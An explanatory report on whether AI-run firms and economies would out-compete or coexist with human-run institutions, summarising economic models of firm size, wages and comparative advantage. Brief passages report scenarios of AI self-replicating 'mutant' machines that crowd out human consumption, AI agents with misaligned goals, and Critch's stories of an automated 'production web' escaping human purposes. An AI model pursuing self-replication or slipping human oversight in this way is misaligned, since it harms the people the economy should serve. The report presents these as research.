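# Economies Run by AI: Whether They Would Out-Compete Human-Run Institutions, and Whether Two Economies Could Coexist

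## What it would mean for AI to manage an economy

Managing an economy means deciding what to produce, whom to hire, what to charge, where to invest and how to regulate. Today, managers make most of these decisions inside firms. Investors, bankers and traders make others, and officials set taxes and rules. In an economy run by AI, AI systems would make most of these decisions instead. Economists and AI researchers study this possibility largely because, if AI systems managed production much better than people do, human-run firms and institutions might lose out to them or survive only in a separate part of the economy.

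In this report, an AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the operating and strategic decisions, whoever owns it. A human-run firm is one in which people make those decisions, even if they use AI as a tool. A law office where solicitors draft letters with a chatbot is therefore human-run, while a shop where an AI system chooses the stock, prices and opening hours is AI-run, even if a family owns it and a person cleans it.

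### How decisions could pass from people to AI

People could hand economic decisions over to AI gradually. An AI system can advise a person who then decides, act once a person has approved, or act alone. Different kinds of decisions could move through these stages at different speeds.

| Decision | Advice | Action with approval | Action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | Software forecasts demand for a new shoe | Software drafts the production plan and a manager signs it | Software starts and stops product lines |
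| Whom to hire | Software ranks the applicants | Software picks a candidate and a manager confirms the offer | Software hires, assigns and dismisses |
| What to charge | Software suggests a price | Software prepares the price list and a sales director releases it | Software changes prices through the day |
| Where to invest | Software rates loan applications | Software sets the terms and a loan officer agrees to them | Software lends and calls in loans |
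| How to regulate | Software flags doubtful tax returns | Software drafts the penalty and an official issues it | Software assesses the tax and fines late payers |

Some of these changes had begun by 2018. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, published that year, the economist Anton Korinek wrote that machines increasingly screened applicants for schools, jobs and loans, and that they traded autonomously in financial markets.

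*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy more finely, into five levels defined by the role left to the user of an AI agent (a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment). At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs everything. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, while a consultant supplies preferences and expertise when the agent asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch. The paper's main claim is that the level of autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, so designers could require a very capable system to ask before every action or let a weak one run unattended. Better AI therefore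 would not by itself produce an AI-run economy. People would also have to hand over the decisions, either freely or because competition left them little choice.

Approval can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of users who lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. A manager who approves 500 proposals in an hour has about seven seconds for each, so her firm is only nominally run by a human.

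*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, describes a model by Zhong that gives one reason why people might let AI make the final decision. In the model, decision-makers act in sequence, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The decision-maker with the highest ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of introducing one should go last. Suppose that a human reviewer corrects 60 per cent of errors and introduces errors in 5 per cent of cases, a ratio of 12, while an AI system manages 40 and 10 per cent, a ratio of 4. The human should go last. If the system improves to 80 and 2 per cent, its ratio rises to 40 and it should go last instead. The model covers yes-or-no decisions where the right action is known and only the execution can go wrong, so it fits invoice checking much better than choosing what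 business to be in.

Nobody knows exactly how much economic action people have delegated to software. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) distinguishes this delegation from using AI tools. It finds ample data on AI investment, adoption, robots and electricity demand, but no worldwide data on delegated tasks or on how often people override the software. Counts of firms that "use AI" are therefore weak evidence of how many are AI-run.

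### A planner, a giant firm or a market of agents

An AI-run economy could have one decision-maker or billions. At one extreme, an AI system working for a government would plan centrally, collecting data on needs, stocks and capacities and issuing production targets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) contrasts markets, which generate prices and quantities from transactions, with planning, which generates targets and shadow prices from reports and models. A shadow price is the planner's figure for how much one more unit of something, such as a tonne of steel, would add to the results of the plan. Economists have argued for a century over whether any planner could gather the knowledge that central planning requires.

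A giant firm would reach something similar by growing. Inside a firm, managers allocate people and machines by instruction, without prices. The classic explanation for why one big firm does not end up producing everything, from Robinson and Coase in the 1930s, is that coordination gets harder as a firm grows. Hadfield and Koh suspect that many of the obstacles come from human limitations rather than from firms as such. People pass on information slowly, know more than they can put into words, and mostly dislike work, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. The survey cites a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms may merge or split their capabilities. As the cost of organising falls, the modelled economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones active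 in many industries.

Investors might push the same way. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) raises the possibility that the best returns will come from pooling as much capital as possible and leaving the decisions to a few agents, human or AI. All this assumes that AI agents coordinate better. Hadfield and Koh treat this only as a possibility, because developers cannot fully specify the goals of the systems they build, and a firm full of agents with slightly wrong goals has its own coordination problem.

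The remaining form keeps the market but has AI agents do the trading. They shop for households, set prices for sellers and bargain for both, so searching takes little effort. But an agent's choices will never match its owner's wishes exactly, and Hadfield and Koh identify two harms from the mismatch. Households get a somewhat worse basket of goods, and prices reflect what people want less accurately. The second harm disappears if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A million copies of one agent biased towards a certain marketplace would still distort prices, because they would all make the same mistake.

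In bargaining, an owner can get better terms by sending an agent that is less eager for a deal than she is, and with AI she can set that eagerness more or less as she likes. But if both sides do this, they can miss a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to a buyer and 60 to its seller, so a sale creates 40 to share. If each side instructs its agent to accept no less than 30 of the 40, there is no sale. Hadfield and Koh call this possibility a race to the bottom.

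These forms could mix. A giant firm might plan inside and trade outside, as large companies do now.

Markets also depend on legal institutions that legislators designed for people. Even legal identity had to be invented. The survey's example is the Qin dynasty, which imposed surnames on its population in order to tax it. AI agents have no equivalent yet, and Hadfield and Koh describe what they would need. Agents would first have to be registered, so that a trading partner knows whom to sue. The law could then make a person or company liable for whatever each agent does. But few legal systems hold anyone liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and owners are giving agents increasingly vague orders (Hadfield and Koh's example is "go make $1 million"). Alternatively, the law could treat an agent like a corporation, able to sue and be sued in its own name, but the agent would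 then need assets that a court can seize. Trading partners would want records of past conduct that an agent cannot erase or forge. Governments might license agents to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, much as they license doctors.

### Who decides, who owns, and whom production serves

Whether an AI agent owns assets is a separate question from whether AI manages the economy. Who makes a firm's decisions, who owns it and collects its profits, and whose wants its output ultimately meets can all vary separately. A family can own an AI-run bakery that sells bread to its neighbours, so AI makes the decisions while people collect the profits and eat the bread. A human-run factory can sell all its chips to AI-run data centres.

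Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a thought experiment in which machines replace the people in an economy step by step. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running program. Each step is good for profits and changes only who decides and who works. Next, an algorithm-controlled investment fund replaces the shareholders, which changes who owns the company. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, so production no longer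 serves the mother or anybody else.

Alexander considers whether that last step could happen by imagining one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, each buying from the other forever. He then argues that such a loop could arise only by accident, because the first companies exist to sell to people, the next ones exist to sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. People would also remain the ultimate stockholders, however many funds stood in between. He still worries about a long chain in which every link serves the one below it slightly wrongly. If each of a hundred links kept 99 per cent of the purpose it received, about 37 per cent would reach the far end. Purpose can't really be measured this way, but the illustration shows why small errors at each link could matter in an economy with many layers.

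An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's survey describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and the market cannot perfectly tell them from sound ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends heavily on the market's imperfect ability to tell the machines apart. Korinek calls this kind of economy "machine-only" because machines produce, buy and reinvest without needing human labour or human customers.

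*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI agents hold digital wallets, own assets and enter binding agreements independently of any human operator. Most hopeful accounts of an AI-run economy assume instead that people will keep holding the shares.

### Shrinking as a share and shrinking outright

The claim that AI-run firms would "out-compete" human-run ones can mean either relative decline or absolute displacement. Suppose human-run firms produce 90 of an economy's 100 units of output. If they produce 100 units twenty years later while AI-run firms produce 900, they are in relative decline, because their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 10 even though their output has grown. If they instead produce only 40 units, or have closed, they have been absolutely displaced.

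Relative decline does not directly take anything from anyone. Human-run firms are displaced only if they lose something they need, such as customers, workers, or the land and energy they use. Relative decline can lead to displacement, since a sector that is a tenth of the economy may have trouble paying what the rest offers for the same land. But it doesn't have to, so an argument that human-run firms would decline in relative terms is not enough to show that they would be displaced.

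### Five terms from economics

A small bakery is enough to explain the vocabulary that the dispute relies on.

A **factor of production** is a lasting input that production does not use up. A bakery's factors are the baker's labour, the oven and the site, while flour, which is used up, is a material. Models of an AI-run economy often add compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on. Land is the usual example of a fixed factor, one whose supply nobody can expand much.

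In economics, **rent** is income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. If the owner of the bakery's corner site would accept 200 a month rather than leave it empty, and rival bakers bid the price up to 1,000, then 800 of that is rent.

A person's **outside option** is the living they could have without taking a given job. A baker who could make 80 a day from a market garden will not bake for 70, but she may have to if she loses the garden.

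A producer has a **comparative advantage** in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Suppose an automated bakery can make 100 loaves or 50 cakes in an hour, and a human baker can make 10 loaves or 10 cakes. The bakery is faster at both, but it gives up two loaves for each cake, while she gives up only one. Total output is therefore highest if the bakery makes cakes only when she can't make enough. The principle doesn't determine what she will earn, or whether it will be more than 80 a day.

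A **bottleneck** is a task or input that limits total output unless it expands along with everything else. If a bakery's oven can bake only 100 loaves a day, a machine that kneads dough ten times faster than the baker won't raise output above 100.

### The idea since 2016, and where opinion divides

Alexander's essay grew out of his review of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of human-like artificial minds, and he credited the philosopher Nick Land with inspiring it. He labelled it speculation and did not expect the future to look like that. Two years later, Korinek modelled the machine-only economy formally. On 31 March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with stories of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. In one of them, a "production web" of automated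 companies becomes self-sufficient. The papers of 2025 and 2026 are more practical. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explores market rules that would steer AI agents towards social goals such as scientific research, and *The Agent Economy* proposes technical foundations for agents that trade in their own right. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating began to produce, exchange and negotiate without being given economic instructions. Those settings were small and artificial, far simpler than a real industry such as steel.

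Views on how an AI-run economy would affect the human-run one fall into roughly five groups. Some people expect AI-run firms to displace human-run firms in one market after another, because they would be faster and cheaper and so win over customers. Others argue from comparative advantage that people would keep paid work however good the machines became. A third group thinks a separate human economy could continue beside the AI-run one with little trade between them, which is the two-economy scenario. A fourth thinks separation would not protect the human economy, because the AI-run one would outbid people for land, energy and materials. The fifth group doubts that any AI could manage a whole economy.

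Some of these are compatible. For example, people might keep their jobs through comparative advantage and still be unable to afford land. The disagreement is mostly about a few factual and political questions: how large the efficiency gap would become, whether work that only people can do would remain a bottleneck, whether wages would stay above what people need to live on, who would own the fixed factors, whether a government could enforce a boundary between the two economies, and how much of what managers know a machine could ever acquire.

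## The view that AI-run firms would displace human-run firms

People who expect AI-run firms to displace human-run ones base much of their case on how easily AI managers could be copied. A company that wants a second excellent human manager has to find, hire and train one, whereas it could copy its best AI manager for the price of the compute.

### Copying a manager

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems able to do basically anything a person can. He thinks the fact that AI workers are digital would matter more than everyone having a very clever assistant, which is what most people mistakenly picture. A company could train one AI engineer in every field it uses and spread the cost over thousands of copies. It could also copy a successful team and have the copies work on a thousand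 projects at once.

Management would change even more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on filtered reports and some 30,000 middle managers. In Patel's scenario, copies of an AI Pichai replace the middle managers. They review code, negotiate and answer customers, while a central copy learns from everything they see. When one copy hands work to another, it can pass on its full working state instead of a summary, losing little. The copies have no careers of their own, so nobody has to check that they are working for the company rather than for a promotion. Patel also suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for the central copy, which would buy the equivalent of millions of hours of strategic planning.

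Better management alone would not displace human-run firms, because well-run companies rarely wipe out badly run competitors. Patel takes his explanation for this from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that companies can't reproduce because they consist of people. An excellent retailer can't make a hundred exact copies of itself, and its own culture tends to decay with age. An AI-run firm could enter a new market with its methods intact, and investors could keep whichever versions did best. Mediocre human-run firms are now protected because the best firm can't be everywhere, and they would lose that protection.

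The consultancy BCG, which sells advice to companies that might face AI-run rivals, made a more commercial version of the argument in 2025. It imagined an insurer with no employees that charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes, but acknowledged that no true AI-only firm existed yet.

Patel was only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work. He does not think one giant firm would inevitably take over. Planning inside a company needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses supply, and a company that grew too large could keep pursuing something its customers no longer wanted. He also expects the long-standing conflict between owners and managers to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

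Copying spreads mistakes too, since all 30,000 copies would share the original's blind spots. The claim that they would all work for the company assumes they have the right goals, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that they would. The essay doesn't quantify any of the advantages, so it can't show whether AI-run firms would put human-run firms out of business or only take some of their customers.

### Competence and coordination

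Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, built a model in *Organizing Intelligence* that quantifies them. They present their results as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. Firms in the model hire people, rent AI copies or do both, and compete for customers. Each person or copy has some skill at each task (competence) and some ability to work with others (coordination). Competence determines how much a firm of a given size produces per worker, and coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

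The paper's worked example has two tasks, coding and writing, and every firm needs both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/coding and 1/writing. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an ordinary average of 5 but a harmonic mean of only 1.8, because her writing holds back everything she makes. In a firm of m workers,

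output per worker = competence × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y*) × 1/(1+m)

where y* is the members' average coordination and φ is the strength of the gains from dividing up the work, which the example sets at 1.75.

In a firm of six coders with coordination of 0.75, dividing the work multiplies each coder's output by 4.48, and building on one another's work multiplies it by another 4.30. But each coder also has to split her attention among colleagues, which divides her output by 7. The net multiplier is 2.76, so each coder makes 2.76 × 1.8 = 5.0 units, compared with 3.6 for a coder working alone. Twelve coders in one firm make 4.8 units each, so they would produce more as two firms of six.

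The gains from dividing work level off while the strain on attention keeps growing. Output per worker therefore peaks at a best size,

m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

With coordination at 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or 6. It rises to 34 when coordination is 0.95 and to 174 when it is 0.99. Competence does not appear in this formula, so an AI system ten times as good at coding and writing, but no better at working with its own copies, would produce ten times as much in firms of the same size.

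The limit on firm size that Robinson and Coase explained disappears once coordination (y*) exceeds 1. The last two terms of the first formula combine into (1+m) raised to the power y* − 1. As the firm grows, this term shrinks towards zero if y* is below 1, which eventually lowers output per worker, but it keeps growing if y* is above 1. If coordination is 1.05, each doubling of an already large firm raises output per copy by about 3.5 per cent, so a bigger firm can always undercut a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call AI of this kind "supercooperative".

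It is not known whether AI could ever reach that level of coordination. Copies of one model need not share the human limits, but today's multi-agent systems fall well short, with estimated coordination equivalent to about 0.48 to 0.68.

### Fourteen people and four kinds of AI

The example has six coders, six writers whose skills mirror the coders', and two coordinators. The coordinators score only 1 at each task, but their coordination is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the coders and writers. Anyone who doesn't work has an outside option worth 0.25. Firms can rent any number of AI copies at 1 each. Output sells for 0.30 in a market so large that fourteen people cannot affect the price.

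Before AI arrives, coders in a firm of their own earn about 1.49 each. In firms with equal numbers of coders and writers, they earn 4.13 with the same coding skill, because the firm averages 5 in both skills and its competence is 5 instead of 1.8. Adding the coordinators raises total output from 165 to 182, and they earn 2.41 each, even though they would score lowest on any test of individual skill.

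If an AI system equals the average person working alone, with skills of 1.69 at both tasks and coordination of 0.78, it makes about 4.9 units per copy. A balanced human team makes 13.8 per person. With the same coordination, the AI would need skills of about 4.7, nearly three times the average person's, to match the team. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". People are bad at different things and can make up for one another's weaknesses, but extra copies of one AI can't do this because they are all bad at the same things.

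This advantage exists partly because the model has only one type of AI. Patel expects firms to run specialised copies, and a firm with one AI for coding and another for writing could combine them as the human team combines people. If the two AIs had the same skills as the human specialists and a coordination of 0.78, they would make 14.7 units per copy, slightly more than the human team makes per person.

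The paper compares four kinds of AI. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is at least as good as the average person working alone. Supercompetent AI is better than everybody at both coding and writing, including specialist coders and writers, but its firms can still only grow to a limited size. Supercooperative AI has only modest skill at these tasks, but its firms have no size limit. Superintelligent AI combines supercompetent AI's skill with unlimited firm size.

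| Kind of AI | AI task skill | AI coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists, about 1 coordinator |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

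Wages are lower with every kind of AI than without it, even where everyone keeps a job. Before AI, skilled people were scarce, and the value of their output set their pay. Once firms can rent unlimited copies of an AI, competition pushes the price of output down to the cost of making it with AI, and pay falls with it.

The fall in wages overstates the loss for anyone who mainly buys what the model's firms make. Wages in the table are in units of compute, and one AI copy costs 1. Without AI, a specialist's wage of 4.15 buys about 14 units of output at a price of 0.30. Under supercompetent AI, her wage is 0.39, but the price in the large market is 0.028, so she can still buy about 14 units. However, she also has to pay for whatever AI does not make cheaper, and the model does not include those prices.

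Which people do best depends on how the AI improves. If it gets better at tasks, coordinators earn more than specialists, because each coordinator raises the output of very capable AI copies. If it gets better at coordinating, coordinators are the first to lose their jobs, while specialists such as coders and writers keep working. The model covers who works in a firm, not who makes its decisions, but coordinators are its closest equivalent to managers. This suggests that AI that is excellent at tasks but poor at coordinating would mostly work in human-run firms, and that AI-run firms would become common only when AI coordination improved.

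None of these cases is a clear example of absolute displacement. Under superintelligent AI, human production falls slightly, from the 182 units that all fourteen people made before to the 165 that human-only firms make. It becomes a negligible share of the total because AI output in the large market grows with the market.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

People in these cases will work for a quarter of the price of an AI copy, so a copy can replace a person only if it is much more productive. To study displacement, Imas and colleagues raise people's outside option to 1, the price of a copy. The two coordinators are then out of work from the start, and the analysis focuses on what happens to the twelve specialists.

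In the gradual case, people and AI work in the same firm. AI coordination is 0.96, and both AI task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. The firm starts with 4.58 specialists (the model allows fractions), has 2.39 when AI skills reach 3.15, and has none once they reach about 3.30. Each improvement makes it worth replacing a few more people. But the human-only firms are already gone when this case begins, so the gradual decline accounts for only a little more than a third of the specialists' jobs.

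In the sudden case, people work in human-only firms. AI task skills stay at 4 and AI coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them. A balanced human team makes 13.78 units per person at a wage of 1. By the paper's formula, AI firms make 13.70 units per copy when coordination is 0.850 and 13.84 when it is 0.854. Human-only firms can match the AI price at the first level but not at the second, because nobody will work for a wage below 1.

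Wages are a poor warning sign of sudden displacement, since they fall only from 1.14 to 1 along the way. The AI firms that take over have about eleven copies each, so displacement can be sudden without giant firms or coordination above 1.

In the general version of the model, which case applies depends on the curve showing the highest output per head a firm could achieve with each mix of people and AI, from all people to all AI. If the curve bulges upwards, mixed firms do best and displacement is gradual. If it sags, mixed firms do worse than a combination of human-only and AI-only firms, so people and AI work separately, and the human firms disappear once AI firms are cheaper. Complementary skills make the curve bulge. A difference in coordination ability can make it sag, because good coordinators are worth most in large firms, and mixing in poor ones keeps a firm small. The curve can also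 change from bulging to sagging as AI improves, so gradual job losses could be followed by a sudden one.

This result does not depend on the formula in the example, but it assumes a single type of human worker and enough customers and staff for firms to reach their best size.

The paper also derives a test for when the last person leaves a firm in the gradual case. The test adds a worker's productivity relative to AI, at the task where she compares best, to the value of her lead in coordination. She leaves once the sum is no more than her outside option divided by the price of a copy. In the paper's illustration, AI is twice as productive at every task, so her relative productivity is 0.5, and the outside option is 0.6. When human coordination is 0.95 and AI coordination is 0.80, her lead is worth about 0.14, so the sum is 0.64 and people stay. When AI coordination reaches about 0.88, the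 lead is worth only 0.10 and they leave. AI has not improved at any task, so tests of task skill would not have detected the cause.

Imas and colleagues find some early evidence consistent with this view. Start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than others of the same age, as one would expect if better task skills let a firm do the same work with fewer staff. Work and earnings on freelance websites fell after chatbots arrived, and freelancers mostly work alone, without a team to make up for their weaknesses. But this is weak support for displacement by AI-run firms, because people run these start-ups and AI's skill at certain tasks could explain both findings just as well.

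### Why human-run firms could last in small markets

The example has a second market in which buyers will take at most 200 units, even if they are free. A supercooperative firm produces more cheaply as it grows, but in this market it runs out of customers before it grows very large. Even an AI firm with a finite best size can run out of customers. In the gradual case above, the ideal AI firm would have about 43 copies and make 610 units, four times what the small market buys.

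Under superintelligent AI, human teams supply 165 of the 187 units sold in this market. One AI firm with fewer than four copies could make all 187 units for 3.66 in compute. Twelve specialists cost 3.00 if each is paid 0.25, which is what they could get elsewhere, and AI makes the remaining 22 units for 0.43. Using people therefore saves only about 6 per cent, and a human team can pay each member at most 0.27. By the same formula, raising the AI's task skills from 12 to 13.5 would push that maximum below 0.25, and the specialists would leave. Imas and colleagues say that the scenario describes AI around the threshold of superintelligence, and they don't consider what happens to human jobs if it improves further.

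The protection also depends on each firm serving only one market. A harpsichord workshop may be safe from an AI-run firm that makes only harpsichords, because there are too few buyers to support a large firm. But a conglomerate whose copied managers ran ten thousand small businesses would have plenty of customers in total. Patel describes roughly this kind of firm when he imagines copying one gifted founder into a hundred industries. If the benefits of coordination carried over from one product to another, niches would be much less safe than they appear in the example.

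### What the results depend on

Imas and colleagues admit that their formula for output per worker is a little "ad hoc", and some of their numbers depend on it. If φ were 1 instead of 1.75, the best size for a human team would be 3 instead of 6, and AI firms would become cheaper than human ones in the large market at coordination of about 0.88 instead of 0.85. The choice of a harmonic mean matters more. With an ordinary average, a coder working alone would have a competence of 5, and teaming up with a writer would not raise it. How well teams of ordinary people could compete with a better AI therefore depends on how much weakness at one task holds back the rest, which surely varies by industry. For example, a better surgeon can't make up for a bad anaesthetist, but good prices can make up for a shop's dull window display.

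The figures in the table are numerical solutions for a market of unlimited size. The paper's checks for new firms that could enter profitably found none worth mentioning, but they do not prove that large finite markets would settle into the same pattern.

The result about giant firms is more general, requiring only that the output of a very large AI-only firm grow faster than the number of copies. If the market is large enough, almost all output then comes from firms about as large as the whole market. For example, if a firm's output grows as the number of copies to the power 1.05, doubling output raises its costs by only about 94 per cent, so splitting production between two firms costs more than keeping it in one. This does not prove that human-run firms would close, since in one of the paper's cases two small human firms survive beside the giant. If size brings no gains or losses, coordination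 has no effect and the model reduces to the usual task-by-task comparison of people and machines.

The result also depends heavily on free entry. In the model, every firm breaks even and no newcomer can make a profit. An outsider may replace a whole industry if she can gain by doing so while leaving all the workers and consumers at least as well off, if necessary by paying them, though a real newcomer would not have to pay the workers it displaced. These conditions guarantee that the most efficient arrangement wins, but they leave out most of what keeps less efficient firms in business today, such as loyal customers, long contracts, licences and the time it takes to build anything.

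Free entry also keeps the giant firm's prices low. A real monopolist might charge more, and human-run firms with higher costs could then survive by slightly undercutting it. Imas and colleagues themselves expect that regulation, competition among AI providers, limits on capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one firm from taking everything.

The assumption that matters most for wages is that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a constant price. A firm that uses AI will pay a person whatever she saves it in compute. If she does the work of half a copy and a copy costs 1, she is worth 0.5 to the firm. If the price of compute doubles, so does her value. A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo also ties wages to compute. If AI-run firms expanded quickly, they could bid up the price of chips and electricity and make human-run firms more competitive for a time. Cheaper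 chips would instead hurt them. If the price of a copy halved while people's outside option stayed the same, AI could undercut human-run firms with half the output per copy that it needed before.

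## The view that people keep paid work through comparative advantage

Some economists accept that AI may one day do every job better than any person, but still think most people could have paid work. They argue that there would never be enough compute to use AI for everything, so firms would pay people for the compute they save, as long as compute is worth saving. This argument is about jobs and leaves open who would run the firms. For example, it is consistent with a cook having steady work in an AI-run restaurant after every human-run restaurant in town has closed.

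### The cost of using compute

The best-known version comes from the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He borrows a textbook example in which an investor types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because an hour of typing is an hour he can't spend on deals. Smith calls the investor's limited time a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that binds one producer and not the other. AI would likewise be short of compute, which people don't need in order to think or lift things.

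In Smith's own example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but together they produce the most, $2,200, if the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient. Smith adds that a society made very rich by AI could pay well for this kind of work. If income per head reached $10 million, patients would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

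Many readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone. In a 2026 repost of the essay, he replied that he had only called such jobs possible, and that they depend on some limit on AI that doesn't also limit people.

The economist Daniel Susskind reaches a similar conclusion from models that arrange all tasks in a line, with machines on one side of a cut-off and people on the other. The cut-off depends on what machines cost as well as what they can do. For example, some robots already fold laundry better than people, but cleaners still do it because they are cheaper. Susskind is more cautious than Smith about pay. He points out that some tasks could remain for people without paying enough to live on, and in some of his models people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero.

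### Reports and meals

Suppose that an hour of compute, with the robots it controls, can produce 100 reports or 20 meals, while a person can produce 1 report or 1 meal in an hour. Each meal made with compute means 5 fewer reports, while each meal the person makes means only 1 fewer, so the person should cook.

If an hour of compute costs r and a restaurant can use compute to produce a meal for r/20, it will pay a worker who makes one meal an hour at most r/20 an hour. Her maximum hourly wage is 10 when r is 200 and falls to 0.10 when r falls to 2.

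The price of a meal has fallen to 0.10 too, so an hour's work still buys her one meal or 5 reports. Without the machines, she could have made only one report in that hour, so she gains by trading with them. If AI could write 200 reports in an hour, her hour would buy 10.

But she could no longer pay her rent. Suppose a room costs 300 a week and nobody can build more rooms. At 10 an hour, she covers the rent with 30 hours of work. At 0.10 an hour, she would need 3,000 hours, and a week has only 168. Her wage still buys as much as before of the things compute can make, but 99 per cent less of anything fixed in supply.

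The answer therefore depends largely on what happens to r. When readers told Smith that he didn't understand how cheap compute would get, he replied that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses would keep rising without limit. If so, r in the example would never fall to 2 relative to everything else.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, gives a formal answer in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI has been achieved, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without bound.

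He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His possible examples include food and energy production, science, logistics, security and decision-making. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples. He offers both lists only as illustrations, but if decision-making is a bottleneck, so is much of what managers do.

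His first result is that firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose that customers want one report with every meal, and that compute writes all the reports while people cook all the meals. As compute grows, it could write more reports, but there would be no meals to go with the extra ones. At some point an extra hour of compute is worth more for cooking meals than for writing reports, so machines will cook too, though people may continue to cook.

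Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which seems to leave the cooking to people but never required both sides to specialise. AI is like a large country trading with a small one. The large country often makes both goods, and its costs set their prices.

Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a worker's contribution is the compute she frees for other uses. If all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's formula for total output is

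output = A × (compute + the compute it would take to replace all human work)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. In the example, call a report and a meal together one unit of output. A unit takes 1/100 + 1/20 = 0.06 hours of compute, so A is about 16.7 units an hour. A person who cooks for an hour saves 0.05 hours of compute, which could have produced 0.83 units, and that is her wage.

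With 10 hours of compute and 20 hours of human work, the economy has the equivalent of 11 hours of compute and makes 183 units. People receive one-eleventh of the output, or 9 per cent. With 1,000 hours of compute and the same human work, it makes about 16,700 units. People still earn 0.83 units an hour, but their share falls to 0.1 per cent. Before full automation, more compute could make human work more valuable, because people supplied something compute couldn't. After full automation, more compute adds to output without raising the value of human work.

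This limit also applies to supplementary work. If people doing it earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, firms would replace them. Only jobs that pay too little to be worth automating stay fully human.

So Smith is right that compute would never become worthless, but in this version of the model its value in terms of output settles at A and doesn't rise without limit. Restrepo's extension of the model to science supports his view more. If AI also does research, better technology raises the output of both people and compute. Suppose that compute grows by 10 per cent a year and that ideas get harder to find at a rate that limits technology's growth to 5 per cent. By Restrepo's formula, output would grow by 15 per cent a year and wages by 5 per cent. Labour's share would still tend to zero, but workers would get steadily richer.

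### Higher wages than when?

Restrepo also claims that average wages would be higher with AGI than before it. To prove this, he imagines a small group of workers who move to a "no-AGI zone" and produce things in the old way. In the example, people without compute divide each hour between reports and meals and make 0.5 units. If the AI economy paid them less than 0.5, moving them to the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges production so that no such move can raise output, so wages must be at least 0.5. In the example, they are 0.83.

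The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone also need land and fuel, they have to outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then no longer holds. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. He also shows that wages and land income combined would still rise, which would benefit landowners but not necessarily their tenants.

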